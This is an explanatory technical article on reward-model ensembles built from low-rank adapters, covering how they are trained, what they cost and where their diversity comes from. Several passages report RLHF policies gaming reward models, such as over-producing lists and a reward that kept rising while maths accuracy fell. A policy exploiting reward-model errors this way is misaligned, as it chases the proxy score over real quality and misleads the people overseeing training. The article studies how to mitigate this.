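# Reward-model ensembles built from low-rank adapters: how they are trained, how their diversity is measured, and whether their errors are independent

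## What is a reward-model ensemble, and why build one from adapters?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the answer. A reward-model ensemble is a group of such networks that score the same answers. Developers average the scores to get a steadier estimate, and they treat a wide spread between the scores as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. With large language models, each member is ordinarily a full copy of a network with billions of weights, so an ensemble takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adapters are small trained additions to one shared network, so building the members from them means each extra member adds relatively few weights.

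Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Reward models remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

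### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models begin as a pretrained language model, called the backbone. In the usual design, a linear layer called the head takes the backbone's last hidden state and outputs the score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*).

The training data contain no scores. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, which gives a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of that choice:

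p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the difference would be −1, the probability about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size 1 − σ, so it is almost three times as large for the wrongly ordered pair (0.73 against 0.27).

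Only the difference enters the loss. Add any constant C(x) to all scores for a prompt and it cancels:

(r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

With C = 10, the two scores become 11.5 and 10.5, and the loss is still 0.31. Two reward models can therefore fit the same data equally well even if one scores both responses to a prompt ten points higher than the other does.

The constant doesn't affect how a single reward model ranks answers to one prompt, but it is a problem for an ensemble, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. If one member scores ten points below the others on some prompt, the minimum over members will almost always be that member's score, and the spread will be large for every answer even if all members rank the answers identically. They add a small term to the loss, η·(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the sum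 of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate reward uncertainty, uses a term of the same form in its ensemble loss. Shifting all of a model's scores by one global constant is simpler, but it doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

### Optimising the score, and going too far

There are two common ways to use the scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) draws n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. No weights change. Reinforcement learning does change the policy's weights, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the usual objective is

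maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the policy at the start of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving it. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 for 16 answers and about 8.4 for 12,500, the largest number that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) drew in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

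A reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising a policy against it exploits its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example from a dialogue assistant. Roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in their preference data were lists, so the annotators showed no preference for lists. For three of the five reward models in one ensemble, reinforcement learning produced a policy whose answers were lists roughly half the time. Those three models had somehow learned to score lists highly, and training amplified this bias.

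Overoptimisation is the point at which the reward-model score still climbs while the true quality of the answers falls. To measure it one needs the true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and watched the gold score, which first rose and later fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed

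R(d) = d·(α − β_g·d), with d = √KL,

where α and β_g are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β_g), and optimisation past that point makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score.

More data helps slowly, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, raising it further adds no gain. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only from about 2.5 to about 3.6. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward,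 log M explained 99.0%, and a linear fit in M explained 57%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the first two but fits linear growth far worse. If extra comparisons help so little, it makes sense to try to get more out of the existing ones, for example with an ensemble.

### What several reward models add

The simplest ensemble consists of k reward models that differ only in their random seeds. Each answer then receives k scores, r₁ to r_k.

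The mean of the members' scores is less noisy than any single member's score. If the members' errors were independent and equally large, the typical error of a mean of five scores would be 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single member's. Averaging does not reduce errors the members share, so the benefit depends on how much of the error is specific to each member.

The members' disagreement is the spread of their scores, usually measured as the standard deviation. It should be informative because preference data constrain the members only on answers similar to those in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were nearly interchangeable on held-out data similar to the training data, where the standard deviation of their accuracies was about one percentage point or less, but they diverged on the outputs of an optimised policy. A high score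 with a wide spread may therefore mean that the preference data were not enough to determine how good the answer is.

The conservative score combines the two numbers:

conservative score = mean(r₁, …, r_k) − β·std(r₁, …, r_k).

The coefficient β sets how much each unit of disagreement costs. An invented example with three members and β = 0.5:

| Answer | Member scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Conservative score |
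| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.95 |
| B | 4.0, 2.5, 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The mean ranks B first, largely because one member scored it 4.0, while the conservative score ranks A first. Coste and colleagues argue against relying on the mean because a single member that overrates an answer can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit the mistake.

Penalty coefficients from different papers are not directly comparable because the formulas differ. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, while Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. If all scores double, the standard deviation doubles and the variance quadruples, so a coefficient tuned for one penalty is wrong for the other. Some authors divide by k when computing the spread and others by k − 1, which makes the standard deviation 22% larger with three members.

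The penalty beats the plain mean in some experiments but not in others. Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of their comparisons and ran best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters. They saw overoptimisation with the mean but not with the variance-penalised score. Zhang and colleagues, using adapter ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter model, found the conservative score about as good as the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues usually found the mean at or near the top, though more cautious scores did slightly better on one summarisation task when the reward models were small. Caution may help mainly when the members are small or the labels noisy, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

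### Why adapters

The obvious way to build an ensemble is to use several full copies of the reward model, but PPO requires all of them to be in memory while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues could not run their ensemble of full reward models with PPO for that reason. Another option is to give a single shared network several heads, but every head then works from the same hidden state, and Zhang and colleagues expected this to make the members much less diverse. Adapters fall between these two designs because each member can slightly change the shared network's internal computation.

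The method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for adapting large language models to new tasks. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the backbone, with d rows and m columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all d × m entries. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or m. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. But BA can change the layer's output along at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adaptation needs few directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

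At the start of training, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted layer gives the same output as the backbone's layer. *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant of the method, still describes this as the usual initialisation. If both matrices were zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. With only B at zero, the first training step changes B alone, and A starts to change after that.

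Each member of an adapter ensemble combines the shared backbone with one set of adapters and one head. Sharing the backbone saves storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with about 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

Building an ensemble from adapters may make its members too similar. They share one backbone and often the same preference data, and before training their adapters leave the backbone's output unchanged. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that adapter members with different random initializations gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that averaging does not remove an error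 that all members share, and that disagreement between members does not reveal it.

Separate backbones don't guarantee separate errors either. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, the list-writing habit appeared just as strongly when they trained the policy against the whole ensemble, even though each member had been pretrained separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. That average kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined. The members of an adapter ensemble have far more in common than the members of either of these ensembles. They need few extra resources because they share almost all their parameters, but they may also share their errors.

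## How are many adapter reward models trained on one backbone, and what do they cost?

To train an adapter ensemble, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the whole backbone together with k heads, one for each future member. They then freeze the backbone and train a separate adapter and head for each member. Sharing the backbone saves storage, but scoring an answer with k members still takes almost as much computation as with k full reward models, because each adapter changes the inputs to all later layers.

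### The two training phases

The backbone in their experiments was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions. The preference data came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF experiments. The recipe has four steps:

1. Attach k heads with random weights to the backbone. Train the heads and all backbone weights together on AlpacaFarm's simulated comparisons, where language models stand in for annotators and the labels are deliberately noisy.
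2. Freeze the backbone and add an adapter for one member.
3. Train this adapter and the member's head on comparisons by human annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other member, each time starting from the backbone of step 1.

Each training run makes one pass over its data. The learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ for adapters and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for full reward-model training. Zhang and colleagues do not report the adapters' rank.

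They added step 1 because training only adapters and heads did not work well. They attribute this to the backbone having learned to write answers rather than predict rewards. Its last hidden state therefore mostly carried information about the next word, which a small low-rank change had to turn into information about quality. After step 1, the hidden state already supports a reasonable score, and the adapters only have to refine it.

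Step 1 also gives all members the same reward-trained starting point. A new adapter leaves the backbone's output unchanged, so at the start of step 3 the adapter ensemble gives the same scores as the head ensemble from step 1. If the backbone has learned to overrate long answers, every member starts with that bias, and only the human comparisons can correct it.

More recent experiments suggest that the first phase is helpful but not always necessary. *RewardUQ* trained ensembles of eight rank-16 adapters, using about 62,000 comparisons in its main setting. When the backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 models, these ensembles scored higher than ensembles of small heads on a frozen backbone, on a measure that combines accuracy with justified confidence. Starting from models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs improved all the methods, but helped those with a frozen backbone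 most. These results are hard to compare directly with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used an older backbone and judged the final policy's answers. A developer can now skip the first phase by downloading a reward-trained backbone, but the ensemble members will then share any biases it has.

### How well the recipe worked

The tests by Zhang and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because they used a 2023 model and only three members per ensemble. For best-of-n, the researchers sampled 50, 100 or 200 answers per prompt and repeated each experiment ten times. They also trained policies with PPO, using five repeats. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a GPT-3 baseline. Every kind of ensemble had a higher win rate than a single reward model. Separate full models and adapters did best with best-of-n, and adapters did best with PPO.

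They then tested the PPO-trained policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10:

| Reward ensemble, as labelled | First turn | Second turn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Heads only | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The row for separate models conflicts with the text. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not run PPO with separate models, yet they describe all the policies in this table as PPO-trained. The row may be for a policy trained against a single reward model, but the paper does not explain the conflict, which remains in a revised version that cites work from June 2024.

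The adapters' lead over the heads is also small. If the ± values are standard errors, as they are in the paper's plots, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.16 and could easily be due to chance.

Training order is a second problem with attributing any advantage to the adapters. Zhang and colleagues trained all the ensembles on both datasets, but they describe a fixed order only for the adapter ensemble, which they trained on noisy simulated comparisons first and human ones last. Part of any advantage might come from ending on the better data. Training an ensemble of heads in the same two stages would have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the adapters.

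### Counting weights

Let M be the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a head and A the number in one member's adapter. Zhang and colleagues give these totals for k members:

- separate reward models: k(M + L)
- one backbone with several heads: M + kL
- one backbone with several adapters and heads: M + kL + kA.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Suppose each adapter has rank 8 and changes two square matrices in every layer. As in the earlier example, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers for each matrix. One member therefore has

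A = 65,536 × 2 × 32 ≈ 4.2 million parameters.

In 16-bit numbers this takes about 8 MB, while the backbone takes about 13.5 GB. A head has about 4,096 weights, or 8 KB. With three members the totals are:

| Design | Memory for weights |
| --- | --- |
| Three separate models | 40.4 GB |
| One backbone, three heads | 13.5 GB + 25 KB |
| One backbone, three adapters and heads | 13.5 GB + 25 MB |

About 1,600 such adapters would fit into the space of one more full copy, so storage hardly limits the size of the ensemble.

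The adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank and to the number of matrices it changes. At rank 128 the adapter in this example would have 67 million parameters, about 1% of the backbone, which is also the usual size according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Changing the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers adds more parameters, because the feed-forward matrices are larger. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LoRA-Ensemble* on a skin-lesion classifier with eight members. Trainable parameters rose from 2.4 to 5.3 million and accuracy from 87.5% to 90.1%, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.041 to 0.077.

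Besides the weights, training stores a gradient for every trained weight, and AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used, also keeps two running averages for each. In 32-bit numbers, these three values take 12 bytes per trained weight, or about 50 MB for the adapter above and 81 GB for the full backbone. The savings begin only in the second phase, because the first takes the same resources as training one ordinary reward model of the same size.

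### Why every member needs its own forward pass

Consider the first layer that has adapters. All members receive the same input x, so the product W₀x is the same for all of them, and the computer needs to calculate it only once. Member i then adds its own term:

hᵢ = W₀x + BᵢAᵢx.

From here on, the members have different hidden states. The next layer uses the same frozen weights for all of them but has to multiply those weights by k different inputs. If the adapters start in the first layer, as in the example above, the members share only the token embeddings and a few matrix products in that layer.

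The adapters add little computation, since B and A need only about 0.4% as many multiplications per token as the frozen matrix they modify. Almost all the extra computation comes from running the backbone again for each member. Scoring 200 answers with three members takes 600 forward passes, compared with 200 for a single reward model.

Placing adapters only in the last layers would reduce the computation needed to score an answer. If three members shared the first 24 of 32 layers and had adapters in the last eight, scoring an answer would take 24 + 3 × 8 = 48 layer computations, half of the 96 that three full passes need. The members would then differ in fewer layers. If they shared all 32 layers and differed only in their heads, scoring would take 32 layer computations.

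Adding BA to W₀ in advance removes the adapter's small extra computation. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that a single adapted model then runs as fast as the original. This doesn't help an ensemble much, since each member has a different sum W₀ + BᵢAᵢ. Keeping all the sums in memory means storing k full copies of the changed matrices, which loses the memory savings of using adapters.

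*RewardUQ* used a machine with four GH200 processors and 378 GB of graphics memory. It tested ensembles of 20 small heads on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested eight-member adapter ensembles only on backbones of up to 4 billion because of their computational requirements.

### Running the members together

A program can run the members one after another, switching adapters in between, or run them together by making k copies of each batch of inputs and sending each copy to a different member.

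Mühlematter and colleagues do the latter by stacking the copies into one large batch, so the graphics processor multiplies all of them by the shared weights in a single operation. At each adapted matrix, the program splits the batch by member, applies each member's Bᵢ and Aᵢ in parallel, adds the results to the shared product and stacks everything again. Each member's head works in the same way. The members share one copy of the backbone in memory, but the intermediate results are stored separately for each member because each has its own hidden states.

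Mühlematter and colleagues measured the cost for 16 members on an image classifier with 87 million parameters. They ran the full models one after another, because a technical problem in PyTorch kept them from running those in parallel:

| | 16 full models | 16 adapter members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1,392 million | 97 million |
| Memory for inference | 22,096 MiB | 2,335 MiB |
| Time to classify one image | 83.2 ms | 14.8 ms |
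| Training time per epoch | 1,824 s | 1,832 s |

The adapter ensemble was more than five times faster on a single image. One image leaves much of a large graphics processor idle, so the processor can handle the other members' copies at the same time. The time saving disappeared in training, which used batches of 32 images. Both designs require similar total arithmetic, as Mühlematter and colleagues acknowledge, so running members together helps mainly when the processor has spare capacity.

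Joint training can raise peak memory. The 16 adapter members needed 15,821 MiB when they trained together, while the full models trained one at a time and so had a peak of only 2,045 MiB. A developer with little memory can also train the adapters one at a time, as in the recipe by Zhang and colleagues.

In a second experiment, on sound classification with eight members, full parallel execution didn't fit, so Mühlematter and colleagues ran the backbone on all copies at once but applied the adapters one after another. Classifying a sound took 73.9 ms, longer than the 58.4 ms for eight separate full models. They attribute this to the sequential adapter steps and a one-time delay in the PyTorch function used to parallelise the rest. Training still took about a third less time, at 348 seconds per epoch against 517. Some saving in training is expected because frozen weights need no gradients of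 their own.

*Soft Specialists* (2026), which uses adapter ensembles to train language models, describes an intermediate option, which is to process the members in groups that fit in the available memory. All groups share one copy of the backbone. Adapter memory grows with the number of members times the rank.

These timings probably overstate the gain for a reward model. The image classifier is small and processes one picture at a time. A 7-billion-parameter reward model processes several hundred tokens of prompt and answer in one pass, and PPO or best-of-n gives it many answers at once. This leaves much less idle processor capacity for other ensemble members.

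### Does joint training change the members?

Suppose the training loss is the average of the members' losses:

loss = (1/k) · [ℓ₁(θ₁) + … + ℓ_k(θ_k)].

Here θᵢ is the adapter and head of member i. Since θᵢ appears only in ℓᵢ, its gradient is 1/k times what it would be if the member trained alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes joint training of adapters as equivalent to independent training, except for a constant rescaling of the learning rate. With AdamW the rescaling is almost unnecessary, because the optimiser divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which nearly cancels the factor 1/k.

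In practice, joint training can differ from separate runs if the program copies one batch to all members. The members then see the same examples in the same order, whereas separate runs can shuffle the data differently. A joint run could also vary the order by giving each member its own examples. This would need few extra resources, because the members share almost no intermediate results.

It also fails if the backbone keeps learning, because every member's loss then changes weights that all members use. Mühlematter and colleagues tried this with four members on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of more than 5,000 species. The ensemble reached 49.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.045 when the backbone was frozen, compared with 44.0% and 0.249 when it was trainable. They suspect that the members became nearly identical. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles of policies on a shared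 backbone, warns of the same problem and proposes separate learning rates for the backbone and the adapters. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by freezing the backbone before training the adapters.

Some losses compare the ensemble members with each other, which requires keeping all the adapters in memory during training. One example is the nuclear-norm method of Zhai and colleagues, which favours differences between adapter matrices.

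### Borrowing from systems that serve many adapters

Companies that offer many customised versions of one language model face a similar problem, because their requests share a backbone but need different adapters. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) summarises two influential solutions. Punica processes requests for different adapters in one batch on a single GPU. S-LoRA manages memory for the adapters and the model's intermediate results together, and supports thousands of adapters at once.

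Most of these systems divide the work as *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes. The processor computes the backbone product for the whole batch and adds to each request the product from its own adapter. The adapter products are harder to compute efficiently because they use different matrices and don't fit into the same large multiplication. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) groups all requests for the same adapter into one multiplication, which is more efficient than handling them one by one. In an ensemble, the requests are already grouped this way, since every member scores the whole batch.

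An ensemble is also easier to serve because it always uses the same few adapters, which can stay in memory, whereas the next request to a commercial server could need any adapter. An ensemble's members usually have equal ranks, while a commercial server can slow down when it runs adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 together. A reward model processes text without generating an answer, so its server doesn't have to handle answers of unpredictable length. Much of the work on serving adapters concerns generating answers token by token, which *InfiniLoRA* describes as substantially harder than processing the input.

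Software built for commercial servers can still waste work on an ensemble. *LoRazor* (2026) shows that the time per step rises with the number of different adapters even when the number of requests stays at 256, because existing software reserves space for the whole batch for every adapter. For eight members that score 32 answers each, it would reserve 8 × 256 = 2,048 rows, although the members need only 256. *LoRazor* instead reserves only enough space per adapter for the largest number of requests that any one adapter has to process. With 128 adapters, this cut the time for the adapter computations by about 28% on two models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In an ensemble, every adapter processes the same number of requests, so this approach would leave little or no waste.

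When a large backbone is split over several processors, they have to exchange partial results for the adapters as well, which adds further overhead. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) restricts some adapter matrices to separate blocks so that each processor can work on its own part. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model split over four processors, input processing ran 1.15 to 1.32 times as fast as with S-LoRA in two of the tested settings, with 3% more adapter parameters. These tests used adapters for text generation, but reward models also have to process input.

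## Where do differences between members come from?

All members of an adapter ensemble use the same frozen backbone, so they can differ only in their adapters and heads. Some of these differences come from chance, while developers introduce others on purpose:

| Source | How it makes members differ |
| --- | --- |
| Random matrix A | Each adapter at first responds to its own few random combinations of the layer's inputs |
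| Random head | Each member starts with different scores and passes different gradients back to its adapter |
| Data order | Members meet the same comparisons in a different sequence |
| Dropout | At every training step, each member ignores a different random part of its inputs |
| Resampled data | A comparison may count several times for one member and not at all for another |
| Disjoint data | No two members learn from the same comparison |
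| Rank, layers or learning rate | Members can make different kinds of changes, or move further from the backbone |
| Penalty for leaving the random start | Members keep some of their initial differences where the data do not settle the score |

Developers can also add a loss term that directly rewards differences between members. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining of full reward models, but developers cannot do this with low-rank adapters because the members share one backbone.

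### The first step with a random A

According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the original LoRA paper drew the entries of A from a Gaussian distribution, while the PEFT library draws them from a uniform one. B starts at zero in both cases, so all adapters start as the same function even if their A matrices differ.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix W. If the members have the same head and see the same first batch, G is the same for all of them. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero, so the first step changes only B. A gradient step of size η gives B = −ηGAᵀ, and therefore

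ΔW = BA = −ηGAᵀA.

Ordinary fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. Each member uses the same gradient but multiplies it by its own random matrix AᵀA, which keeps only the components along r random directions of the input.

The size of the resulting disagreement is easy to calculate in a simple case. The calculation is an idealisation made for illustration, not a published result. Take one layer and one training token whose input to that layer is the vector x. The gradient then has the form G = gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. For a test token with input z, the output changes by

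ΔW z = −η · g · (Ax · Az).

Only the number Ax · Az differs between members. It is a sum of r random products, one for each row of A. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance s², then across members

mean = r · s² · ‖x‖ · ‖z‖ · cos

standard deviation = s² · ‖x‖ · ‖z‖ · √(r · (1 + cos²)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between x and z. If the score depends linearly on the layer's output, the spread of the score change, divided by its mean, is

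√((1 + 1/cos²) / r).

| Rank | Test input like the training input (cos = 1) | Mostly unlike it (cos = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

At rank 8, a training step changes the members' scores on a familiar input by amounts that typically differ by half the average change. On an unfamiliar input, the spread is larger than the average change, so the same step raises the score in some members and lowers it in others. A higher rank makes the members more alike at this stage because AᵀA lets through more of the gradient.

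However, the penalty in a conservative score uses the standard deviation itself, not this ratio. By the formula above, the standard deviation after a single step is about 1.4 times as large at cos = 1 as at cos = 0, so the members disagree more on the familiar input than on the unfamiliar one.

Further training can reverse this. Suppose A stays fixed and B trains until every member has changed the training token's score by the same amount c. If x and z have equal length, the change for the test token has mean c · cos and standard deviation c · sin/√(r − 2), for ranks above 2. The members now agree completely when cos = 1. With rank 8 and cos = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.4c, twice the mean. Disagreement can therefore indicate an unfamiliar answer, but only after training has brought the members' scores for familiar answers together.

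Members can have very different weights but similar scores. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and the adapters have rank 8, the cosine between two members' first updates ΔW typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The updates are almost orthogonal, yet both raise the training token's score by a similar amount. So it probably helps little to make the A matrices exactly orthogonal, as *SOS-LoRA* (2026) does for several adapters that it combines in one model. Independent random matrices of this size already overlap by only about 8/4,096, or 0.2%.

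Real adapters differ from this simple case in several ways:

- **Many layers.** The example in the previous section had 64 adapted matrices per member. If each had its own random A and all contributed equally to the score, their random deviations would partly cancel. The relative spread would fall by a factor of √64 = 8, from 0.5 to about 0.06.
- **Another optimiser.** AdamW's first step moves every entry of B by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. This would lower the 0.5 in the table to about 0.27.
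- **Long training.** Once members have different hidden states, they also receive different gradients, and their A matrices start to change. Small differences can then grow from layer to layer, although the shared labels keep pulling the members together on the training data.

The cancellation across layers may explain why Zhai and colleagues suspected that their randomly initialised members were too alike.

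### Random heads and the pull back to the start

The calculation assumed that all members have the same head. *RewardUQ* instead gives each adapter a new linear head, so the members differ from the start. The score is w · h, where w is the head's weight vector and h is the last hidden state, so the gradient with respect to h points along w. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so training at first pushes the members' hidden states in almost unrelated directions.

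Zhang and colleagues train the heads together with the backbone before they train the adapters. The heads learn from the same comparisons, so they probably already agree on most ordinary answers when adapter training begins. Training the heads first gives each member a better starting point but likely removes much of the diversity that random heads would have provided.

Randomly initialized heads also lose diversity as they train. On a frozen backbone without adapters, fitting a linear head to comparisons amounts to logistic regression. If the data determine all the head's weights, there is one best solution, and every head approaches it wherever it starts. The heads stay different only in directions that the data don't constrain. Ordinary weight decay removes those differences too, because it pulls all the heads towards zero.

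*RewardUQ* therefore pulls each member towards its own random start. It adds

(λ/d) · ‖θ − θ_init‖²

to that member's loss, where θ holds the member's d trained parameters, θ_init holds their initial values and λ sets the strength. If the comparisons contain no information about some direction, different members keep different weights there and can disagree about answers that depend on it.

*RewardUQ* applies the same loss to small heads and to adapters, but the loss should work less well for adapters. Each adapter starts with a random matrix A and a zero matrix B. If a strong penalty returned all members to their starting points, their A matrices would differ but every product BA would be zero, so the members' scores would differ only because of their heads.

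### Data order and length of training

An early study tried to separate the effect of random initialisation from that of data order. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained ensembles of five adapters on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer multiple-choice questions. The adapters had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices of the attention layers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, Wang and colleagues compared three settings with five trials each:

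1. different data orders, same initial adapter
2. different initial adapters, same data order
3. same data order and same initial adapter.

Wang and colleagues judged diversity by how much the ensemble improved on its average member. Random initialisation and data order were each enough to make the ensemble useful, but data order contributed more. Initialisation usually matters most in networks trained from scratch, but adapters have less of this randomness because only the matrix A is initialised randomly. Wang and colleagues caution that one can't cleanly separate the two contributions, and recommend using both sources.

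Dropout helped less in their experiments. They trained one adapter with dropout on its input and left dropout on during testing, so that five passes gave five different predictions. Using these five predictions was only marginally better than using a single ordinary prediction. This result doesn't show how much dropout adds when several adapters are trained separately, each with its own random masks.

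The length of training matters because members need time to move apart. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the data and tested three ways to limit overconfidence in each member:

- **A KL penalty** for moving the member's predictions away from those of the pretrained model. Strong versions could make the benefit of the ensemble disappear, since they pull all members towards the same predictions.
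- **Early stopping** after one, two or three passes. This could also remove the benefit.
- **Very strong weight decay on B**, with a coefficient of 100 to 1,000 instead of the usual 0.01. At their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it shrinks B by 0.5% to 5% at every step. It preserved the ensemble's benefit best.

An adapter ensemble trained without any such regularisation, on only 411 examples, reached 41% accuracy on science and technology questions from the MMLU benchmark, with a calibration error of 0.40. Its members were often confidently wrong on the same questions. Regularisation usually improved calibration but often lowered accuracy.

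These results come from a 2023 model that picks one of four or five options, so the numbers do not transfer to reward models. The finding on early stopping is still a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues train their reward models for a single pass, and Wang and colleagues' result suggests that data order may add little diversity in that case. But the number of training steps probably matters more than the number of passes, and a large preference dataset can provide many steps in one pass.

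Shared training before the members separate also reduces diversity. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small character-level language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued with different data orders. The later they separated, the less the finished models disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that this limits LoRA ensembles in particular, since their members separate only after all of pretraining. Training the whole backbone on preferences first, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes the shared part longer, so it should reduce diversity somewhat, although none of these experiments measured the effect on reward models.

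### Rank and learning rate

Developers can change the rank or the learning rate for the whole ensemble, or give each member different settings. In the first-step calculation, a higher rank makes members more alike because it passes on more of the shared gradient. Later in training, a higher rank also gives each member more freedom to fit its own data. In *POETS*, which trains ensembles of answer-generating policies, raising the rank of the last-layer adapters from 16 to 256 made the policies more diverse. *POETS* weights the data differently for each policy, which gives the policies different data to fit. With identical data, a higher rank may increase diversity much less.

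The learning-rate schedule and data augmentation can also affect diversity. *ST-LoRA* (2026) collects adapter members over a single training run for segmenting agricultural images. Without a schedule or augmentation, its members were less diverse than an ensemble of full models, in which all weights are trained. Lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve increased diversity among the adapters but reduced it among the full models. Augmentation, which trains the models on altered versions of the images, increased diversity in both and brought the adapters close to the full models' level.

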